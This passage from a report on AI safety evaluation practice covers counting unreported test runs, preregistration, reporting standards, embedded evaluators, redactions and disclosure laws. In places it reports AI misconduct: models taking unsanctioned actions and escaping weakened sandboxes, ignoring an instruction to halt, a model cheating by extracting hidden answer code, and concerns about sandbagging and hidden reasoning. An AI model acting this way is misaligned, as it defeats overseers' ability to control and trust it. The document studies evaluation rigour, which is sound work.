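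Larger batches reduce the problem. At a true rate of 21%, a tester needs 13 runs to bring the chance of a clean batch below 5%. If the tester can choose the best of four batches, each batch needs 19 runs.

The same arithmetic applies to rarer behaviour in AISI's follow-up. In one experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the task with a summary of its earlier work. They had added an explicit instruction to the summary not to go ahead with the unsanctioned plan. The model went ahead anyway in three of 25 samples, or 12%. At that rate, a batch of five samples would have missed the behaviour 53% of the time, and at least one of four such batches would have missed it 95% of the time. Readers can calculate this because the researchers published the total number of samples as well as the number in which the model went ahead.

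| Published result | What it seems to support | What it supports after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 left a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Mythos 5 in 39% | Mythos 5.2 breaks out far less often | A large fall in this test, which hidden runs can't plausibly explain but suspicion of being tested might partly explain |
| Mythos 5.2 3.1%, Opus 5.5 3.3% | Mythos 5.2 is slightly better | No difference shown |
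| Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | It does so about a fifth of the time | It can do so, and often did under these conditions; the rate in ordinary use is unknown |
| Thought experiment: five clean runs | The model keeps within its limits | A true rate of up to 45%, or up to 58% if the batch was the best of four |

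## What a safety report should disclose about its tests

To interpret the five clean runs, a reader needed only to know how many batches the tester had run. Most details that system cards leave out can be stated just as briefly, and developers usually have them on file.

The disclosures below start with those that narrow a reader's estimate of m the most. The order is a judgement and would differ for some claims. The running example is the invented team that tested its model on cyberattack tasks in twelve configurations and published only a score of 44 out of 100.

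### What to disclose, most useful first

A safety report has to disclose, first, the number of runs and configurations. Readers need it to put an upper limit on m and to calculate a global p-value or the upper limit for the best of m clean runs. The report also has to define a run, since the team could call its twelve configurations a single evaluation. Finally, it has to list how many graders and definitions of success the team tried, because these choices can turn twelve runs into 72 possible scores, as shown earlier.

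Readers only need to know about runs that could have supplied a published figure, so developers that test their models automatically every night don't have to list every run. A company that runs 200 evaluations a night for 90 nights makes 18,000 runs. If it decided in advance to publish each evaluation's last run before release, the other 89 nights add nothing to m, and one sentence stating the rule covers all 200 evaluations. Developers that regard the number of checkpoints or prompts as a trade secret could give a range instead. A reader who knows that there were between 10 and 20 runs can correct for 20, which may overcorrect but is better than guessing.

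A report should also give the dates on which the developer chose its threshold, its scoring rule and the result it would publish. If the team had settled on one grader and one definition of success before the first run, the 72 possible scores would fall to 12. If it had also chosen the published configuration in advance, m would be 1, although the score of 44 would still be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state whether they set their thresholds before or after running the test. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the threshold was always 50 or was raised from 40 after the scores came in.

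The report should list abandoned tests so that a developer can't keep its test count low by leaving runs unfinished. For each one, it should say why and when the team stopped and give any score so far. If a team stops a 100-task test after 60 tasks with 33 solved, the model was on course to score 55, and the run probably counts as a look at the results.

Testers who have to account for every failed idea may try fewer ideas or keep them out of the log. A developer could therefore report only the total hours spent on informal probing, as long as it doesn't use the probing to support a reassuring claim. It would still have to report any serious problem the probing uncovered.

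Stopping and exclusion rules usually matter less. Checking for significance five times and stopping at the first success, as in the earlier example, raises the chance of a false positive about as much as running three independent tests would. A reader can calculate the worst case for exclusions from the number of answers the team dropped. Suppose the team reports 10 harmful answers out of 488, or 2.0%, after dropping 12 as ambiguous. If all 12 were harmful, the rate was 22 out of 500, or 4.4%.

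A report should also name the checkpoints the team tested and the one it released. Four of the invented team's twelve runs used the latest checkpoint. If the team would never have published a result from the other two checkpoints, m falls from 12 to 4. Under STREAM, a developer that didn't test the released model itself should estimate how much its abilities differ from those of the versions tested.

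Reporting results with and without safeguards separately at most halves m in a simple case, but it makes the meaning of a score much clearer to readers.

Raw counts let a reader calculate how many unreported tests a claim could withstand, though they don't narrow the range of possible values for m. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may be no better. With the raw counts, a reader can calculate a p-value for that gap, which is about 0.43 if the errors are independent. This is more reliable than checking whether the two intervals overlap, because the difference can be significant even when they do.

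### A completed entry

The invented team could have written the following entry. It includes one additional run with safeguards switched on.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model solve at least 50 of 100 cyberattack tasks? |
| Runs | 15 started, 13 completed |
| Configurations | 3 checkpoints × 2 prompts × with or without a code tool, all without safeguards (12 runs); 1 run with safeguards |
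| Checkpoints | A (4 May), B (25 May), C (15 June); C released on 6 July |
| Threshold | 50 tasks, set on 20 April; first run on 6 May |
| Result that decides | Highest score without safeguards, chosen on 20 April |
| Scoring | One automatic grader; a task counts if the model solves it in any of ten attempts |
| Stopping and exclusions | Every completed run covered all 100 tasks; no exclusions |
| Abandoned runs | 2, after server failures at tasks 9 and 31, before grading; both repeated in full |
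| Prompt 1, without and with tool | A: 36, 40; B: 37, 42; C: 39, 44 |
| Prompt 2, without and with tool | A: 38, 43; B: 40, 48; C: 41, 56 |
| Highest score | 56 (95% confidence interval 46 to 65) |
| Same configuration with safeguards | 6 (95% confidence interval 3 to 12) |
| Conclusion | The model reached the threshold, so stricter safeguards apply |

With these scores, a reader can check whether the 56 was a fluke and see what raised the results, neither of which is possible from the published 44 alone. The twelve scores without safeguards average 42. If every configuration had a true success rate of 42%, at least one of the twelve would reach 56 only about 4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The highest score rose from 43 to 48 to 56 across the three checkpoints, which suggests that the next model may do better. The code tool added seven tasks on average, but it added 15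 when the team combined it with the latest checkpoint and the second prompt.

System cards are already long, and forty entries like this one would add perhaps 20 pages, but these could go in an appendix or a spreadsheet. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that many of its requirements took only a few sentences. They also provide a three-page template.

### With and without safeguards

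The last two scores in the entry differ by 50 tasks, and a reader who saw only one of them would misunderstand the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should always publish scores both with and without safeguards. A test with safeguards estimates how well the protections work. A test without them estimates what people could do if they got past the protections, for example by using a jailbreak, retraining the model through a service the developer offers, or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that define it).

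Bowen and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses harmful requests is probably safe to release, even as a download. One that lacks the abilities but doesn't refuse may be safe for now, but its developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model. If a model has dangerous abilities and reliably refuses, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled service but shouldn't let people download it. If it has the abilities and doesn't refuse, the developer should strengthen its safeguards before any release.

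A score of 6 out of 100 tasks with safeguards could come from a harmless model or from one that scores 56 without them. A reader who has both scores can estimate what happens if the safeguards sometimes fail. If attackers got past them on a fifth of the tasks, chosen at random, the model would solve about 16 of the 100.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' practice in early 2025 and found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. For Gemini 1.5, Google gave results only with safeguards, although it let customers retrain the model on any data they chose. Anthropic tested dangerous abilities on a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't report how often that version refused, or any results with safeguards. OpenAI published both sets of results for its o1 model.

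Removing the safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two tests of chemical and biological ability, possibly because the extra training to stop it from refusing also made it less capable. Developers should therefore publish both scores, even when they expect the one without safeguards to be higher, and readers should treat the higher one as the better estimate of what the model can do.

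Some details could help an attacker, such as the wording of a prompt that raised the score from 44 to 56, so the sample entry calls the prompts only 1 and 2. The score itself seldom helps an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's confirmation in the report. ISED likewise separates what evaluators can tell the public from what they should share only with trusted bodies or with the developer.

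### Registering a test in advance

Readers have to trust the developer about the dates in the sample entry. Registration means filing a dated, unalterable record of a planned test before anyone knows its result. The record should include the claim, the model version, the tasks, the grader, the threshold, the rules for stopping the test and excluding data, and the result that would count against the claim.

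*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* provides a template for behavioural experiments in which AI models take the place of human participants. The template calls for the full text of every prompt, the limits on time and computing, and a rule for handling refusals. The outcome can depend on whether a researcher drops refusals, retries them or counts them as a separate category.

The paper illustrates the danger of leaving such choices open with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of the experiment, with different models, prompts, questions and ways of handling outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or a reverse effect. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that happened to agree and presented their agreement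 as evidence that the finding was robust.

A developer may not want to publish its plan early, because the plan could reveal an unreleased product or let the test questions leak into training data. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which commits it to the plan without revealing the contents. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file with the same string.

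The developer adds a long random number to its plan, calculates the hash of the two together, and publishes the hash somewhere that records the date. After the test, it releases the plan and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the plan hasn't changed. The random number stops people from guessing the plan from its hash. Without it, if the plan followed a standard template and only the threshold was unknown, a rival could try all 100 possible thresholds until one produced the published hash.

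A dishonest developer could file ten plans with different thresholds and reveal only the one that its model passed. To prevent this, a public register could number the hash of every plan and require developers to reveal each plan by a fixed date. Readers could then count the plans that remained secret to estimate how many tests went unreported.

A hash proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that the developer hadn't already run the test. In a drug trial, the patients' results don't exist when the company files its plan, but an AI developer can test a finished checkpoint as often as it likes before filing. It could try 20 prompts on Monday, register the one that made the model look safest on Tuesday, and run the official test on Wednesday. If the model's answers vary little between runs, the official result would probably be close to the one from Monday.

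The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks researchers how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. If researchers report that they tried 15 prompts, which isn't necessarily wrong, a reader can set m at 15. The template still relies on them to remember their early trials and report them honestly.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

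*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a solution that depends less on honesty. Researchers develop their method on existing models, then register it with a list of the kinds of future model that would qualify for the official test. They run that test on the first qualifying model to appear after registration. Since that model didn't exist when they registered, they can't have tuned the method to it.

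Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020. The researchers assumed that it had written none of them, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories. The second day was no more likely than the first to have fewer calories.

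The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in at least 53% of the diary pairs. A configuration that produced a false result on one model failed to produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. This failure rate stayed at 60% or more when they assumed a cheating researcher would choose the configuration strategically.

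They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The diary figure alone is weak evidence that deliberate tuning fails to transfer. That task used only 100 pairs, so a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. If all the hacks had been luck of this kind, about 69% would have failed on the next model, which is close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. The protocol is still useful if it blocks lucky results, and the researchers report that it remained effective in several checks with other thresholds.

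Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for researchers who use AI models to classify or generate data. A developer that makes a safety claim about a particular model can't test the next one instead, but it could register its evaluation before the final checkpoint exists, perhaps two weeks before training ends. It could then no longer choose the prompt that made the finished model look safest. This would probably work less well than in the study, because successive checkpoints resemble each other more than models from different companies do, so a prompt that makes an earlier checkpoint look safe is more likely to do the same for the final one. When Thomas and colleagues considered only models from a single company, the protocol still blocked at least half of the hacks. A developer could also train the model to do well on the registered test, so it would need to keep the tasks from the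 people training it.

### Would existing standards reveal a missing test?

STREAM comes closest, because one of its 28 criteria asks a developer either to report results from major variations of a test, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that it ran none. A developer that had hidden all such results would have to lie to meet this criterion, whereas at present it can say nothing. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote STREAM, hope that routinely reporting variations will discourage cherry-picking.

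However, the criterion doesn't clearly require every variation, so a developer might satisfy it by publishing three out of ten. A separate criterion covers the number of runs behind the published figures, but not the number of other runs. STREAM assesses only the evaluations that appear in a report, so a developer loses no marks for omitting one. Its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and it isn't enough to assess attacks by human testers or studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task.

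Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three cards were published before the standard existed. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one card, and no card met the other seven. The best-documented evaluation in the Gemini card met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23. None of the cards included a clear statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Three cards from one season can't represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

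Whether a new model appears more capable than an older one can depend on which version of a test the developer reports. OpenAI's version of a virology test asked for one correct answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI hadn't hidden anything, because the recommendation came after its report, but a developer that had run both versions could have reassured readers by publishing only the first.

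*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format of the same name for describing how an evaluation took place, and warns that even rigorous evaluations can mislead if developers report them selectively. The format covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, their access and resources, any conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. It doesn't include a count of the tests, but the resources could set an upper limit. For example, evaluators with 10,000 hours of computing time can't have made more than 200 runs of 50 hours each. In practice, reports give little of this information. The 20 that Staufer and colleagues examined averaged 0.35 for access and resources on a scale from 0 to 2.

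Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built to collect public results, can't reveal a test that nobody has published. Its designers left trial runs and advance commitments to registration systems because they thought that requiring these details would discourage evaluators from using the cards. But the system does divide benchmarks into their parts, such as algebra and geometry in a mathematics test, so a reader may notice that a developer has reported only some of them.

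International guidance doesn't fill the gap. In its post, ISED asks evaluators to explain their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and recommends being as open as possible by default. It doesn't ask them to disclose tests they ran but didn't report. The post is part of a series from a network of ten governmental members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced the network's first guide to good practice in July. The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover attacks by testers or evaluations of AI agents, though according to the guide, many of its practices apply to agents too. The sandbox escapes and unsanctioned hacking described earlier came from tests of agents.

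The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers automated benchmarks and focuses on what models can do, according to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton that urges NIST to broaden it. The guidance would be voluntary, so it could encourage but not compel a developer to disclose an unfavourable run. In November, NIST opened a separate draft for comment until 22 February, according to *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much AI improves people's ability to do something.

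### Counts without content

A developer that rejects most of these disclosures might still agree to publish a bare count, such as "we ran 12 configurations and report one". The count helps when the main worry is that a good result was luck. Suppose a developer publishes a clean run of 500 independent prompts to show that its model fails less than 1% of the time. By the earlier calculation, the result supports that claim only if the developer did no more than seven runs, so it would not be enough if the developer disclosed 12.

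If a report gives only the number of test runs, readers can't check a claim that testers found no sabotage, because a single unreported case would refute it. They also can't tell whether the unreported configurations were more dangerous than the published one. The hypothetical team could disclose all 12 runs without telling readers about the 56.

The report could reveal the problem by adding that one run had reached the threshold, without disclosing any prompt, tool or checkpoint. Giving the highest score would be even more informative, because the right response to a score of 51 differs from the right response to an 80. Outsiders would still need a way to check the figures. But if a developer will give only two numbers about its unpublished runs, the most useful are the number of runs and the worst result.

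## How outsiders can check that nothing was left out

A developer that leaves a bad run out of its system card can also leave it out of the number of runs it reports. If the invented team had reported eleven configurations instead of twelve, readers could not have told from the card that one was missing. Outsiders need a way to check the count, and the options range from asking the developer to promise that it is complete to letting an inspector examine the developer's records.

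### A signed statement

The easiest check is a completeness attestation, a signed statement from the developer that it has left out no material result. This won't expose a developer determined to lie, but it turns an omission into a false statement, which is riskier for a company. It also forces someone at the company to look for omitted results.

METR's "assurance checklist" comes close to such a check. METR first used it with OpenAI in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Readers couldn't judge the answers for themselves. According to Sato, a METR staff member, METR's redactions from the GPT-5 report included details and specific wording of the checklist, though none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

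Later that year METR used a similar list with Anthropic and published the questions. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage. The checklist had ten main assumptions, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, including in earlier checkpoints, and that monitoring had been good enough to notice if it did. The broadest was that METR had received all the information Anthropic knew of that researchers would consider essential for putting an upper limit on the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

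These are well-chosen questions. The first covers the early checkpoints that system cards usually skip, and its condition about monitoring prevents a company from answering "we saw nothing" when it never looked. The second makes the developer consider what a reviewer would want to know. But it concerns only one kind of danger, and the developer decides what counts as essential. It also covers only what the developer knows, so it would not have revealed anything like the break-ins that later went unnoticed in Anthropic's transcripts for seven months. Anthropic's answers remain confidential, so the public knows it completed the checklist but not which assumptions it confirmed.

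One item on the checklist covered training pressure on the model's reasoning, meaning rewards or penalties for what the model writes while it works through a problem. Such pressure can teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

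The correction mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR agreed that the overall risk was low, but thought the model might still do simple misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down, especially after training pressure of this kind. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but the error would have gone uncorrected if METR had only collected answers.

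METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

A single interview is very little evidence. Suppose one in ten of the employees METR might have interviewed knew of a result that contradicted the checklist and would have mentioned it. With one interview, METR would miss it 90% of the time, and it would need 29 interviews to bring that below 5%. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, since someone with bad news may be unusually keen to talk or unusually wary.

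### What evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators who can inspect a developer's records can check some of its claims themselves. Their agreement with the developer determines which records they can see, and therefore which omissions they can catch, as well as how much they can tell readers.

In older arrangements, the developer controlled much of what the evaluator saw and published. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a small number of its own tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. An evaluator with those 212 scores can notice when the system card omits one, but not when the developer has withheld a score from both the evaluator and the card.

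OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

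An outside tester can show how much a result depends on scoring, as METR did in the same evaluation. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust. Publishing only one could have made Sol look much weaker or much stronger.

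In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the developer for weeks or months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team of six from METR and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four participating organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

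| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Can the developer veto publication? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Yes | Any part of the review |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and raw reasoning | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the post | Part of the same approval |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Employee-like | No | Any non-public information |
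| Apollo Research embedded at OpenAI | Agreed areas, for six people over four months | No | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Transluce embedded at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts, over six weeks | No, but it can't publish results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay does little harm if it gives the company time to fix a security flaw, but one that lasts past the model's release leaves users without the result when they most need it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so the table shows the best terms Anthropic offers.

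Transluce will see only selected evaluations. It can judge their quality, but it may be unable to tell whether another evaluation gave a worse result unless the transcripts contain evidence of it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so the public will be able to see any refusals. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will read what the public can't.

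Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also cover information that an employee mentions but no document shows. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but almost any finding from inside a company will include something confidential.

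METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closer to a search for missing results. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, with access to checkpoints, test runs and monitoring records. METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Although this could reveal a great deal about that run, it may not reveal anything about the company's other runs.

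OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage the people most likely to know about a missing test. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

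The terms were in dispute within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). If Meinke is right, a clean report from Apollo would provide little evidence about OpenAI's training in general. Apollo had at least insisted on the right to explain the assessment's limits in public, so readers will know how far to trust the result.

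### Evidence that only the evaluator has seen

Wide access does little for readers if the evaluator can't share what it learned. The clearest example is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and it got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

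Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

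A marked redaction is much better than a silent one because readers know that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is. They still can't tell whether it would have made them more or less worried. In its 2025 review, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions one by one. It found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance, and it identified the only ones that were material to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore be fairly confident that the redactions in that report hid nothing important.

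A report can also omit evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 summarised internal evaluations and a staff survey without publishing them. The report had no redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A developer can therefore face less scrutiny if it leaves confidential results out when writing a report than if it includes them and then redacts them.

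Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full November assessment so that the committee could see what METR saw. Anthropic declined on 4 December on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. In his reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but argued that Parliament could still receive a confidential copy, which he requested by 11 December. His point seems right, because fear of helping competitors is a reason to limit who reads the evidence, but not to withhold it from a committee that doesn't compete with Anthropic and can keep it confidential.

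Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators deliver only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it is rigorous or just friendly to the developer. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" developers' claims should be the priority, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. That objection is fair for a claim such as "the risk is low", but it applies much less to whether a developer ran twelve configurations or thirty. Checking that number requires good records but not a settled science of AI risk.

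### Leaving without a trace

A developer can also influence the published record by withdrawing from an evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. METR confirms that any participant could "exit silently" until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR prepared a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could probably have learned METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

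Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and four have a serious weakness. If three of those four leave, the public report covers seven companies, one of which has a serious weakness. Readers see a rate of 14% when the true figure is 40%, even though every finding in the report is accurate. This is Rosenthal's file drawer problem, with whole companies missing instead of individual studies. Readers can't correct for it because they can't tell a company that withdrew from one that METR never invited.

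There is no public sign that any company left the pilot, and the four that stayed include the developers most readers would have wanted to see. Still, the option to leave could have affected the report even if nobody used it, since an evaluator has a reason to be gentle when a participant can leave at any moment. A simple remedy is to name the participants at the start. If METR had done this with the ten invented companies, readers would have seen three of them disappear and known that between one and four had a serious weakness.

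The pilot was stricter in other ways. The companies had no right to approve the public report and received a courtesy draft only a week before publication. But they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report therefore omits some details that supported its main claims, without marking where they were removed.

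### Evaluators who need to be invited back

METR runs on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its reliance on good working relationships with the companies is probably a greater threat to its independence than money. METR acknowledged this reliance in the *Frontier Risk Report* and said it influenced both the silent exit and how hard METR resisted redactions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A commenter on METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

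The criticism describes METR's incentives fairly, and METR's candour about them doesn't remove them. Its record suggests that it still criticises developers despite them. In May 2026 it publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because that part relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic later gave METR more access. A reader might reasonably trust METR not to publish anything false, but still suspect that some mildly embarrassing findings go unpublished.

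Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige the developer to act on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 evaluation reports from outside organisations. It identifies 179 findings that indicated a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers could find no specific, proportionate response from the company on the public record. Only one case led to binding action by a government. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the 86% figure could overstate how often developers ignore warnings.

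### What the law requires

Every check described so far depends on the developer's consent. Three laws or codes now require at least some disclosure, but they differ in whether a developer must hand over its results or only a summary.

| Rules | What the developer must provide | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | None under the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
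| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public; summaries about internal use go to a state emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Summaries broadly like California's | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European code comes closest to requiring a complete record. It covers models with "systemic" risks, such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. Companies that sign it must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and compare scores across model versions and test settings. The invented team would struggle to argue that this requirement didn't cover its twelve configurations. Signatories must also supply at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, chosen at random so that companies can't pick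 only flattering ones. Five samples will usually miss rare behaviour (95% of the time if it occurs in 1% of cases), but the AI Office can ask for more.

The code is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way. Companies also make the first judgment about which results are "relevant". From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine companies that give incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. But the AI Office would first need to suspect that something was missing, and the public would see only the summary.

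The main duties in SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. A summary can be accurate and still leave out the worst of twelve runs, but the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Publishing the 44 and omitting the 56 might well break that rule. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they have to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator who later suspected an omission would have an unredacted version to look for.

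New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. Amendments agreed with the governor made the act similar to California's.

A company with annual revenue of $40 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.2 billion. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which such a company takes in about every 13 minutes. The company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

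None of these rules clearly requires a developer to publish the number of runs behind each result. They help most when someone inside the company is willing to report an omission. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. A tester who sees a colleague drop a run with an unfavorable result may not know whether the omission meets that standard. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that nothing was left out. In 2025 Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks, which is reassuring only to the extent that employees knew about the channel and trusted it.

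### What trial registers add, and how well companies obey

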